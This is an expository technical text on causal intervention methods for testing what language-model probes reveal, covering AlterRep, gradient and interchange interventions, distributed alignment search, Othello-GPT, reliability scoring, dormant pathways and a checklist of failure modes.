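A linear probe for two labels divides the space of activation vectors with a flat boundary, and the simplest way to change its prediction is to move the vector to the other side. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, introduced a method for this called AlterRep. It uses the directions w₁, …, w_m that iterative nullspace projection finds, each scaled to length 1. If positive values along these directions favour "plural", the changed vector is:

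$$h' = h_N + \alpha\sum_{i=1}^{m} |w_i \cdot h|\; w_i$$

Here h_N is the part of the vector outside these directions, which AlterRep keeps unchanged, and α sets the strength of the change along them. If the vector at "man" has a value of −2 along some direction, α = 1 changes it to 2, its mirror image across the boundary. The experiments used α = 4, which would change it to 8.

All the probes that supplied the directions will then provably predict the target. The proof doesn't cover other proxies, which may combine the same directions differently or use information in h_N, so a researcher still has to check the modify condition on separately trained probes. AlterRep also assumes that the property has two values and that the network encodes it linearly.

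The team tested whether BERT uses the boundaries of relative clauses in sentences such as "The skater the officers love [MASK] happy". To make the verb agree with "skater", BERT has to treat the masked verb as outside the clause "the officers love". When AlterRep moved the vector at the mask towards "inside the clause", the probability of the wrong verb rose by up to 14 percentage points, with the largest effect in layer 7. The probability didn't change significantly in sentences where both nouns had the same number, as expected, since the boundary makes no difference to the verb there. Moving the vector in random directions didn't produce the predicted pattern. Probes could detect the boundary at every layer, but the interventions had the predicted effect only in the middle layers.

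Moving the vector towards the true value, "outside the clause", comes close to a correct intervention. BERT made few errors to begin with, and across all sentences this move lowered the probability of error by at most 2 points. On the sentences where BERT had given the wrong verb the higher probability, the drop was up to 16 points. We would expect this if BERT had misrepresented the clause in those sentences, but because they were chosen for BERT's errors, any disturbance that made its predictions less confident would also lower the probability of error. The fair comparison is with moving the vector in random directions on the same sentences.

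### Following a probe's gradient

Gradient methods also work with nonlinear probes and with more than two labels. Training adjusts a probe's weights to reduce its loss, whereas these methods keep the weights fixed and adjust the activation vector:

$$h^{(k+1)} = h^{(k)} - \alpha\,\nabla_h L\big(q,\, g(h^{(k)})\big)$$

L is the cross-entropy loss between the target q and the probe's prediction, and α is now the size of each step. The researcher repeats the step until the prediction is close enough to the target. For a linear probe with two labels, every step follows the probe's weight vector, so the procedure adds a multiple of that vector. With a nonlinear probe, the direction can change from step to step. The target can be any distribution, and an even split among the labels would turn the method into an ablation.

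Nothing in this rule protects other properties, so Harding proposes adding a penalty for each one:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L\big(q,\, g_Z(h^{(k)})\big) + \sum_{Y \neq Z}\lambda_Y\, L\big(g_Y(h^{(0)}),\, g_Y(h^{(k)})\big)$$

Z is the property to change and Y stands for each property to preserve. The added terms compare what the probe for Y predicts now with what it predicted from the original vector h⁽⁰⁾, and λ_Y sets how much that property matters. In the "waltzes" example, one of these terms could preserve the word's position in the sentence's structure. The penalty has no effect on the first step, when nothing has changed yet, but it discourages any later step that would disturb Y. Because the method trades off changing Z against preserving Y, it doesn't guarantee that Y stays the same, and it covers only the properties that the researcher trained probes for.

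The formula uses one probe for each property. Summing the losses of several proxies would be closer to the modify condition, and leaving a few out would give an independent check. The method still assumes that changing the probes' predictions also changes what the component reads, and two studies show how this assumption can fail.

### Redundant copies and quiet directions

When a network stores a property twice, an intervention that follows the probe's gradient changes only the copy that the probe uses, and later layers may use the other one. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, built dropout probes to prevent this. At each training step, they set randomly chosen entries of the activation vector to zero before passing it to the probe. A probe that relies on one copy will often lose it, so it learns to use both. They turned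 dropout off when computing the gradient for the intervention, so the intervention changes every copy the probe has learned to use.

They first checked that BERT stores syntax redundantly. They split each 768-number vector in layer 4 into two halves and estimated how much information each half carries about a word's depth in the sentence's parse tree. The halves carried 2.2 and 2.6 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), but the whole vector carried only 2.7. If the halves carried separate information, the total would be close to 4.8.

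The team then used ambiguous sentences such as "The man saw the girl and the dog [MASK] tall". The verb should be "was" if the man saw only the girl, and "were" if "the girl and the dog" belong together. Moving the vectors towards the second structure should favour plural verbs. The intervention had little or no effect with ordinary probes for word depth, but a much larger effect with dropout probes that lost 40 per cent of their input at each step. Using its earlier method, the group had found no sign that a version of BERT trained to answer questions used syntax, but with dropout probes it found clear effects.

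The dropout probes predicted syntax less accurately than ordinary probes, but they worked better for changing the network's behaviour.

The team also nearly carried out Harding's test for misrepresentation. They asked the question-answering model 288 questions such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?", where the verb shows that the answer is the cabinet. Moving the vectors towards the correct parse improved the model's answers, and the improvement was usually larger when the probes used more dropout. This suggests that some of the original vectors misrepresented the syntax, although the method had no term to preserve other properties.

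Interventions based on these probes never shifted the output probabilities by more than 1 per cent in two versions of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Because the same method worked on the other models, this is better evidence that these two don't use syntax than an isolated failure would be, but they may still decode syntax in a way that the probes missed.

Harding suggests that one dropout probe might replace the whole proxy set. That seems too optimistic. Dropout pushes a probe to use more of the information its architecture can find, but a component with a different architecture may use a different kind of information.

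A more recent study found a problem even with simple linear probes. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied probes that predict a number, such as a person's year of birth. Their analysis splits the activations into principal components, which are perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated. The weight that the best-fitting probe puts on each component is:

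$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

Here cov is the covariance between the component and the target, σ² is the component's variance, λ is the penalty on large weights and n is the number of examples. Without a penalty, a direction along which the activations hardly vary can get a huge weight from a tiny covariance, because the formula divides by a number close to zero. A very small change to the vector along that direction is then enough to produce the desired probe output, but it barely changes what the network does.

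The team tested this on Llama-2-7B with prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". They took the value along a probe's direction from one person's activation vector, put it into another's, and measured how far the predicted decade was from the first person's. The average squared error was 13.7 both with no intervention and with the unpenalised probe, even though that probe predicted birth years best. A penalised probe reduced the error to 7.1. The unpenalised probe also failed in a small transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process. The team had fitted that probe to every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so sampling noise can't fully explain the failure.

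Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty that made the intervention work best, and fitted and tested the probes on the same data. Their result shows that some penalty can help a great deal, but not that choosing the penalty by prediction accuracy, as is usual, would find such a penalty. It does support limiting the proxies' weights. It also shows why an intervention should move many proxies, since a single probe can be very easy to move.

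### Borrowing a vector from another input

Interchange methods build the intervention from a second sentence, without a probe. The researcher runs the network on a sentence such as "The men with the children [MASK] at us", copies the vector at "men" and puts it in place of the vector at "man" in the original sentence. The two sentences differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, so if BERT now ranks "wave" above "waves", the vector seems to have carried that information.

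Harding objects that the swap changes the reading to "plural" only if the borrowed vector represents "men" as plural, and leaves other properties alone only if the network represents them in the same way for both sentences. The sentences can't guarantee either condition, because networks often treat inputs very differently even when they look alike to people, which is one of the reasons for studying their representations.

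The researcher can partly answer this objection by applying the proxies to the borrowed vector before using it, and discarding the vector if they don't predict "plural" or if proxies for other properties no longer give their original predictions. The swap then has to meet the same conditions as any other intervention.

The objection is harder to answer when the researcher is testing for misrepresentation. To correct "waltzes", they would need a vector from a sentence where BERT treats the word as a noun, and that vector would also carry information about the other sentence. As Harding points out, the experiment would show what happens if the vector represented the word the way BERT represents it in another sentence, which is not always the same as representing it correctly. Suitable pairs are also hard to find for most properties, since few real sentences differ in only one respect.

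### Matching the network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system, gives a stronger case for interchange methods. Suppose the proposed algorithm first finds the subject's grammatical number, then chooses the matching verb form. The researcher runs the algorithm on one sentence, but replaces the subject's number with its value from a second sentence, and records which verb form the algorithm chooses. The researcher then makes the corresponding swap inside the network and compares the outputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps where the two outputs match.

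According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a match under these swaps is evidence that the network implements the algorithm. This also partly answers Harding, because the method tests its assumptions over many pairs of sentences. If the borrowed vectors often misrepresented their own sentences, the network would often choose a different verb from the algorithm, and the accuracy would fall. High accuracy is therefore evidence that most of the vectors represent the property as the algorithm requires, although it doesn't show that any particular vector does.

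Swapping a whole vector also replaces everything else it carries, such as the identity of the word. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which learns which part of the vector to swap. With a single direction v of length 1, the new vector is:

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \big(v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}}\big)\,v$$

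The base is the input whose processing the researcher changes, and the source is the input that supplies the new value. The search uses gradient descent to adjust v so that the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible. It can also learn several directions at once, and *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended it to learn how many to use.

This search learns directly from the network's behaviour, not from labels as an ordinary probe does, so it can't settle on a direction that the network ignores. In Emneby and colleagues' experiment with birth years, it reduced the error to 6.4, slightly lower than with the penalised probe. In their small transformer, the penalised probe's directions were within about 29 degrees of those the search found, while the unpenalised probe's were almost perpendicular.

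However, the learned part may not encode the variable the researcher had in mind. For example, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* reports a perfect match for a network that judges whether one word entails another, but the part that seemed to encode entailment consisted of smaller parts encoding the identities of the two words.

The search for a mapping can also be too flexible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can match any algorithm if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complicated. A match would then provide no information about the network. Probes have the same problem, and researchers again deal with it by restricting the mapping, usually to a linear one. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*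 (2025) supports that choice, noting that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that encodes one of the algorithm's variables nonlinearly.

The search can fail with a linear mapping. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used such a search to look for the carried digit in four-digit arithmetic problems, in two versions of a language model. The search selected about half of the 4,096 dimensions, but swapping them produced the exact answer the algorithm predicted in only 1 of 64 held-out pairs for one version and 8 of 64 for the other.

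### Changing the board in Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), in which Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on millions of lists of moves from the board game Othello. The network, Othello-GPT, was never given the board or the rules, but its top-ranked next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. The team then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time at every layer, while the best nonlinear probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.

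Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, point out that a clever probe could work out the board from the list of moves even if the network never did. To address this possibility, Li and colleagues used the gradient of a nonlinear probe to change the state of one square, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted both illegal moves included and legal moves missed as errors. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors with the intervention and 2.68 without it.

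The intervention worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59 without it. An interchange method couldn't be used for this test because no sequence of legal moves produces the vector it would need to copy. Legal moves also depend on many squares, so the low error suggests that the intervention left the model's representation of most of the board unchanged.

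The team had to repeat the change at every layer from the fourth onwards. Later layers also take in vectors from earlier moves, which still carry information about the original board, and in one example the next layer reversed the change. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) notes that changing a single layer still had some effect. But the main result shows that the network uses board information across several layers, and doesn't isolate how the layers after a given point read a single vector.

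The linear probes had performed poorly because of their labels. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", meaning the player whose turn it is and the opponent. Linear probes then reached up to 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with about 75 per cent for colours. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the measurement and found nearly the same difference, with 98.6 per cent against 74.5 per cent.

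Colours are harder to probe for because the players take turns, so "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next. To find a disc's colour, a probe has to combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is. A linear probe can't do this, for the same reason that it can't tell whether two entries of a vector match.

With the new labels, Nanda and colleagues could change the board by simple addition. Adding a multiple of the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction at each layer flipped a disc with an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the gradient method. Adding the "empty" direction removed a disc with 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the gradient method.

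These results don't show that the network reads "mine" and "yours" rather than colours. On any turn, changing a disc from black to white also changes it from "mine" to "yours", or the reverse, so the two interventions have the same target board. The better evidence is that linear probes are much more accurate with the new labels, and that some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's.

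Later work extended the result to other networks. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found that seven language models trained on Othello all learned the layout of the board. *MetaOthello* (2026) found that the probes for one game could change a network's predictions in a second game nearly as well as the second game's own probes.

However, the board does not fully explain how Othello-GPT chooses moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, late in the game, the network often had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the layer where their probes could recover the full board. Changing the network's representation of the board still changed its predicted moves late in the game, with an average of 0.112 errors. The network may therefore use the board alongside a simpler method that works when few squares are empty.

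## Checking that an intervention hit its target and spared the rest

A change to the vector at "man" that is meant to alter only the subject's number can disturb other properties, because the same 768 numbers carry a great deal of other information. If BERT then switches from "waves" to "wave", the altered number is the obvious explanation but not the only possible one. Harding gives an example using the sentence about the man and the children. A researcher makes a number probe uncertain, predicts that BERT will now give "waves" and "wave" roughly equal probability, and finds that it does. Unknown to the researcher, a probe for the sentence's grammatical structure now predicts a nonsensical parse. BERT may have lost track of which noun is the subject, which could also produce an even split.

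### The control condition

The control condition is meant to rule out such false positives. An intervention a meets it for another property Y if every proxy for Y makes nearly the same prediction before and after:

$$D_{KL}\big(g_Y(h(s)) \,\|\, g_Y(a(h(s)))\big) \approx 0 \quad \text{for every proxy } g_Y$$

Some interference is hard to avoid. Suppose the probes for number and another two-label property have weight vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.3. The vector at "man" scores 4 on the number probe and 2 on the other, so the second probe gives its label a probability of 0.88. Deleting the number direction lowers the second score by 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, and the probability falls to 0.69, a divergence of about 0.15 bits.

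Harding notes that some directions must overlap once there are more properties than dimensions. Any increase in uncertainty would also satisfy the ablate condition, but nullspace projection pushes its own probes all the way to an even split. A gentler intervention would disturb other properties less, but its effect on the verb would be harder to detect.

### Choosing what to hold fixed

Harding's definition requires the control condition to hold for every property other than the target. No successful intervention could meet this requirement if it is taken literally. The property "singular subject, plural nearest noun", for instance, is true of the example sentence. Changing the subject's reading to "plural" makes this property false, so any accurate proxy for it has to change its prediction. Infinitely many such properties can be defined from the target, so the researcher has to choose a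 finite list that leaves them out. Proxies for these derived properties can still serve as a check, since their predictions should change as the properties' definitions imply.

Harding recommends controlling for properties that appear in some plausible explanation of the network's behaviour. Candidates can come from experts or from prompting the model. Extra probes take little compute, so the list can be long. For the choice between "waves" and "wave", it should include at least the number of the nearest noun, the tense, the identity of the noun and which noun is the subject. A change in any of these could explain a change in the verb even if the subject's number stayed the same.

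In ordinary text, many of these properties are correlated with the target. The researcher can reduce this problem by testing on inputs that remove the correlation, such as a set with equal numbers of sentences for each combination of singular or plural subject and singular or plural nearest noun. This makes it easier to distinguish a change in the output of the noun's probe from a change in the output of the subject's.

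For properties that nobody thought to list, Harding suggests preferring the smallest change to the vector that meets the ablate or modify condition. This is sensible, but it favours tiny changes along directions where the activations hardly vary. Such changes can alter a probe's output without affecting the network, as happened with the unpenalised birth-year probe, so limiting the proxies' weights is especially important here.

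A third precaution is to compare the intervention with random ones of the same size, either moving the vector the same distance in random directions or deleting the same number of random directions. In 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.04 with any given probe, so a random move barely affects the proxies for other properties. An intervention that disturbs them no more than this has passed a demanding test. The same comparison is much easier to pass for behaviour. If the chosen intervention changes the verb and random ones don't, the chosen directions affect BERT's output, but this may be because of some other property.

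### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, score interventions on these requirements. They train one set of probes to build the interventions and a second set, called validation probes, on separate data to judge the results.

Completeness measures how close the validation probe's prediction P̂ for the target property is to the intended one after the intervention. For an intervention that sets a new value, such as "plural", the formula is:

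$$C = 1 - \delta(\hat{P}, P^*)$$

Here P* gives "plural" a probability of 1, and δ is the total variation distance, which for two labels is the absolute difference between the two distributions' probabilities for either label. If the validation probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.80 after the intervention, completeness is 0.80.

For an intervention that removes a property with k labels, the intended prediction U is an even split:

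$$C = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(\hat{P}, U)$$

The fraction scales the score to range from 0 to 1. A predicted probability of 0.55 for "singular" gives a completeness of 0.90.

Selectivity compares the validation probe's predictions for another property Y before and after the intervention:

$$S = 1 - \frac{\delta(\hat{P}_Y, P_Y)}{m}, \qquad m = \max\big(1 - \min P_Y,\ \max P_Y\big)$$

The divisor m is the largest possible change from the starting prediction. If the probability that the nearest noun is plural falls from 0.90 to 0.60, selectivity is 1 − 0.30/0.90, or 0.67.

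Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, averaged first over the test sentences:

$$R = \frac{2CS}{C+S}$$

If an intervention does nothing to a vector that the probe confidently classifies as "singular", its selectivity is 1 and its completeness is close to 0. The ordinary mean of these two scores would be about 0.5, but their harmonic mean is close to 0.

These scores are easier to use than Harding's conditions but less strict. They rely on one validation probe for each property, whereas Harding requires every proxy to agree, and an average can hide sentences where the intervention failed. Completeness also doesn't account for the probe's output before the intervention. If a probe already gives "singular" a probability of only 0.60, a removal method that does nothing scores 0.80.

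### Six interventions on BERT

Canby and colleagues tested six methods on agreement sentences from Wikipedia, using 40 per cent of the sentences for each set of probes and the rest for testing. They intervened on the vector at the masked verb to change the subject's grammatical number. They measured selectivity on the number of the noun just before the verb, when that noun was not the subject. About 83 per cent of the sentences had no such noun, so they could measure selectivity on only about 17 per cent.

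The grammatical numbers of the subject and the other noun were correlated. In the test sentences that had both, the other noun was singular after about 86 per cent of singular subjects and 71 per cent of plural ones. The team removed this correlation from the validation probes' training data but left it in the intervention probes' data, because researchers often cannot remove such correlations in practice. In the final layer, the validation probes predicted the subject's number with 99.4 per cent accuracy and the other noun's with 88.4 per cent.

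Increasing a method's strength generally raised completeness and lowered selectivity, so the table gives each method's final-layer scores at its most reliable strength setting.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Sets a new value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Sets a new value, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Sets a new value, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
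| PGD | Sets a new value, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Nullspace projection | Removes the property, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the property, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack are gradient methods from research on fooling image classifiers. FGSM takes one step, moving every entry of the vector up or down by the same amount according to the sign of the probe's gradient. PGD takes many smaller steps, and AutoAttack combines several attacks. Moving all 768 entries, including those that hardly matter to the target, may be one reason for FGSM's low selectivity.

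The gradient methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was in layers 10 to 12. The removal methods came last in nearly every layer. PGD and FGSM in layer 4 achieved the best balance of any method in any layer. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode number less linearly in its earlier layers, so evidence for linear encoding in the final layer may not apply to the middle ones.

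They also fed the changed final-layer vectors into BERT's output step, which had chosen the right verb form 98.6 per cent of the time before the changes. AlterRep reduced this accuracy to nearly zero at most strengths. The gradient methods could lower accuracy as much, but only at strengths beyond their most reliable setting, where selectivity was much lower. Reliability and behaviour were least clearly related for the removal methods.

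The team takes the general trend as support for its scores, but the comparison favours methods that set a new value. If such a method works perfectly, BERT should choose the wrong verb every time. Perfect removal should make BERT choose at random, so the largest drop we would expect from removal is about half as big. The trend within each method is better evidence, but even there the changes in accuracy mostly followed completeness, so they are a weak test of the selectivity scores.

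### When the validation probe is out of its depth

Validation probes are themselves proxies, so BERT may not decode number as they do. They also have to classify vectors unlike any in their training data. This may explain the most surprising result in the table, which is that AlterRep had a completeness score of 1.00 and nullspace projection had 0.33, even though both used the same classifiers.

Canby and colleagues offer this explanation themselves. A vector pushed towards "plural" can be compared with the natural vector for the same sentence with "boys" in place of "boy". No English sentence has a subject like "boy" without number, so there are no natural examples of what the vector should look like after number is removed. They argue that the problem lies in the idea of removing a property, more than in any particular method.

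However, a completeness score of 0.33 doesn't establish whether the information was still there. It means that the validation probe still gave one label a probability of about 0.83 on average. If that label was usually correct, the information remained. If it was correct no more often than chance, the probe was making high-confidence predictions at chance accuracy because the vector was unfamiliar. Measuring the probe's accuracy after the removal would distinguish these cases.

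Some of the information probably remained. The main results use nonlinear validation probes, which can detect what linear removal leaves behind, and completeness was higher when the team used linear probes. Using an even split as the target may also have lowered the scores. About 70 per cent of subjects in the test set were singular, and a probe that always predicted this proportion would score only 0.60, even though it had learned nothing from the vector.

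The refit test avoids the problem of unfamiliar vectors by training a new probe on them, but it shows only whether the number can still be recovered. Canby and colleagues prefer validation probes because, like BERT's later layers, they have to handle the changed vectors without further training. But two decoders that weren't trained on such vectors can still respond to them differently, so an even split from a validation probe doesn't guarantee that BERT is uncertain too.

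Even a vector pushed far beyond the natural range for plural subjects can get a perfect score from a probe, so researchers should also compare the changed vectors with those from real plural sentences.

### Probes that rely on a correlated property

An intervention can also go wrong because its probe relies on a property correlated with the target. This is expected when the correlated property makes the probe more accurate, but Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that it can happen even when the target's own features allow perfect accuracy.

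Their proof concerns max-margin classifiers, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Logistic regression approaches the same solution if it trains long enough on data that a linear boundary can separate. Suppose each vector has only two entries, the first for the subject's number and the second for the nearest noun's, with positive values for "plural":

| Subject | Nearest noun | Vector | After one deletion |
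|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | Plural | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Singular | Singular | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Plural | Singular | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| Singular | Plural | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |

A probe for the subject's number could classify all four vectors correctly using only the first entry, with the nearest vectors at a distance of 1 from its boundary. Giving both entries equal weight puts all four about 1.41 from the boundary, so training leads to this probe instead. Using the second entry moves the first two vectors, which were the closest, farther from the boundary. It moves the other two closer, but they started more than 1.41 away.

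Nullspace projection then deletes the direction (1, 1). This erases the nearest noun's number from half the sentences but leaves the subject's number in the other half, so the second round has to delete (1, −1), which leaves nothing. A network that used only the nearest noun would then fail completely, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that it used the subject.

To test this on real data, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers only on examples where a given property had a single value, so the classifiers could not have learned to use it. One classifier detected whether two sentences contradict each other, and the property was the presence of negation words like "nobody". Removing negation should have made no difference, but nullspace projection eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance whenever negation and contradiction were at all correlated in the probe's data. On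 two sets of tweets, with the author's gender or race as the property, accuracy fell below 60 per cent.

Stopping the deletions early didn't solve the problem. In a synthetic task, a classifier had to detect number words, and the deletions were meant to remove information about sentence length. In one version, accuracy didn't drop until after several rounds of deletion. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. The deletions had mixed information about length with information about number words, so a classifier that had ignored length now depended on it.

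Canby and colleagues reply that this evidence covers only linear removal, and that the most serious limitations mostly don't affect methods that set a new value. Their own scores only partly support this. The removal methods were weak on completeness, but they scored highest on selectivity, which reflects how little an intervention damages other properties. Such damage is Kumar and colleagues' main concern. AlterRep and the gradient methods also rely on probes, and nothing in how they work protects them from a probe that has learned the wrong property.

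The better remedy is to break the correlation in the intervention probes' training data. Kumar and colleagues also propose a measure of how far a classifier relies on the correlated property:

$$\psi = \left|1 - \frac{\text{accuracy where the correlation fails}}{\text{accuracy of a clean classifier there}}\right|$$

For a probe of the subject's number, the relevant sentences are those where the subject and the nearest noun differ in number. The clean classifier is a probe trained on sentences where the nearest noun's number never varies. A score near 0 means the probe does as well as the clean classifier.

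### Effects through an inactive pathway

Even an intervention with the expected effect on behaviour may work by a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies a number x to its output. It has three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

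The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Only the third transmits information from the input to the output.

If we now run the network on x = 1 and swap in the value along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run on x = 5, the hidden vector changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for x = 5. But the third unit hasn't changed. The swap used the variation in the first unit to activate the second, so the output doesn't show that the intervention found where the network stores x. The intervention would fail Harding's modify condition, because a probe that reads the third unit still predicts 1.

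The team found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and then breaks off as John is giving something to someone, the model fills in "Mary". This requires information about which name came first. Using distributed alignment search, the team found a direction for this information in the 3,072 hidden units of one feed-forward network, where earlier work had found no significant contribution to the task. At least 2,304 dimensions of that space have no effect on the feed-forward network's output, so the search can exploit many disconnected directions.

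Makelov and colleagues checked for a dormant pathway by removing the disconnected part of the direction and repeating the swap. They also swapped the whole vector. The table shows the average reduction in the model's preference for the right name, measured in log odds. A reduction of more than 100 per cent means the preference reversed.

| What they swapped | Feed-forward units | Residual stream |
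|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward network, the effect mostly disappeared without the disconnected part, and swapping the whole vector slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, all three swaps had similar effects. (No direction there is disconnected from everything later, so the team removed the part that three important attention heads can't read.)

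Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this test also rejects good explanations. In the small network, the third unit clearly carries the signal, but its direction (0, 0, 1) also has a disconnected part. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the swap then raises the output only from 1 to 1.8.

This calculation doesn't rescale the shortened direction, whereas Makelov and colleagues define swaps for directions of length 1. Rescaling it to length 1 brings the output to 5, so the third unit passes. This removes the loss completely, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make it larger. But the misleading direction also passes after rescaling, because only one direction in this network affects the output and both shortened directions point along it. So the small network can't show whether the test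 works, and the argument has to rest on GPT-2.

Wu and colleagues note that the feed-forward direction changed the model's answer only 4.2 per cent of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. A large percentage reduction can also be trivial. If the swap lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5 per cent to 50.25, its margin above 50 per cent halves, but the model's answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues respond that several parts of a model often contribute to the same task, and that three components with effects this large would be enough to change the answer.

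Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion" because the result is a real fact about the geometry of the activations. For understanding how a component ordinarily reads its vector, the name matters less than whether the pathway is normally active. Makelov and colleagues admit that the feed-forward network could contain two meaningful signals that usually cancel out. But they found an even more effective direction after replacing the network's weights with random ones, so finding such a direction is very weak evidence that the network learned to use it. They recommend working in the residual stream and looking for evidence beyond the final output.

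Searches that select for a larger effect on the output are especially likely to find dormant pathways. A probe trained only on labels is less likely to use a dormant direction, because such a direction by definition hardly varies with the label.

### Comparing the effect with a whole-vector swap

A November 2026 study turns the whole-vector swap into a general check. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, start from the fact that small changes to a vector have approximately additive effects. If Δ is the difference between two vectors, w is the gradient of the output and Δ splits into perpendicular parts, then:

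$$w \cdot \Delta = w \cdot \Delta_1 + w \cdot \Delta_2 + \dots$$

If swapping one part of the vector has a larger effect than swapping the whole vector, the remaining parts must counteract that effect. The larger effect is therefore not evidence that the part isolates the property more cleanly.

In a movie-review task, distributed alignment search learned a direction in the last vector before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Swapping that direction moved the answer 2.98 times as far as replacing the entire review. The training objective had rewarded ever larger effects. Across models and tasks, changing only the objective, so that it targeted the effect of the full replacement, removed most of the excess.

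In six small models, swapping the whole vector had no clear effect at 4,630 locations, even in combination with another part of the sentence. Intervening on the learned direction had a significant effect at 4,300 of them. An effect on the output is therefore poor evidence that the network uses a location, unless swapping the whole vector there also has an effect.

They recommend reporting the ratio of the learned direction's effect to the effect of swapping the whole vector, and repeating the intervention with the attention weights frozen. In one case the learned direction had 8.5 times the effect of the whole swap, and freezing attention removed 89 per cent of the learned direction's effect, so it had worked mainly by changing where the model attended. The check takes at most five runs per test pair. For the vector at "man", the check would involve replacing it with the whole vector at "men"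 from the matching sentence, then comparing the resulting change in the verb with the change from the probe-based intervention.

The ratio measures only the size of an effect. In Makelov and colleagues' small network, the misleading direction has the same effect as the whole swap, so it would pass. Their residual-stream direction, which they validated in several other ways, has a larger effect than the whole swap, so it would fail. A high ratio is a reason to investigate further, but a normal one doesn't prove the direction is right.

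### A checklist of failures

| Failure | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The target property survives | Held-out proxies keep their old predictions, or a refitted probe succeeds | Change more directions, and treat unchanged behaviour as inconclusive |
| The intervention moves the probe but not the network | Probes change sharply after a tiny change along a direction that hardly varies | Limit the probes' weights and move several proxies together |
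| A listed property changes too | Its proxies move more than they do under random changes of the same size | Reduce the strength or penalise changes to that property |
| An unlisted property changes | Behaviour changes on sentences where the target can't matter | Find the property, add it to the list and repeat |
| The intervention probe uses a correlated property | It does worse than a clean probe where the two properties differ | Retrain it on sentences where they vary independently |
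| The validation probe misjudges an unfamiliar vector | It is confident after removal but no more accurate than chance | Refit a probe and compare the changed vectors with natural ones |
| The effect uses a normally inactive pathway | It far exceeds the effect of a whole-vector swap, or depends on a disconnected part | Work in the residual stream and repeat with attention frozen |
| The intervention does general damage | Random changes of the same size harm behaviour as much | Use a smaller change or fewer directions |

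## Comparing the probes with what the network responds to

An intervention tests one change to a vector at a time, while a gradient estimates the network's response to every small change at once. A researcher can therefore use the gradient to compare the network's responses with those of the proxies.

Take the sentence about the man and the children, and let M be BERT's score for "waves" minus its score for "wave", before BERT's last step converts scores into probabilities. The gradient g of M with respect to the vector at "man" in layer 6 is a list of 768 numbers, one for each number in the vector. For a small change δ to the vector:

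$$M(h+\delta) \approx M(h) + g\cdot\delta$$

Computing g takes one backward pass through the later layers, the same calculation that training uses to adjust weights. The same change δ shifts the output of a linear proxy with weights w by w · δ. If g · δ and w · δ rise and fall together over many changes, the later layers and the proxy respond to much the same thing.

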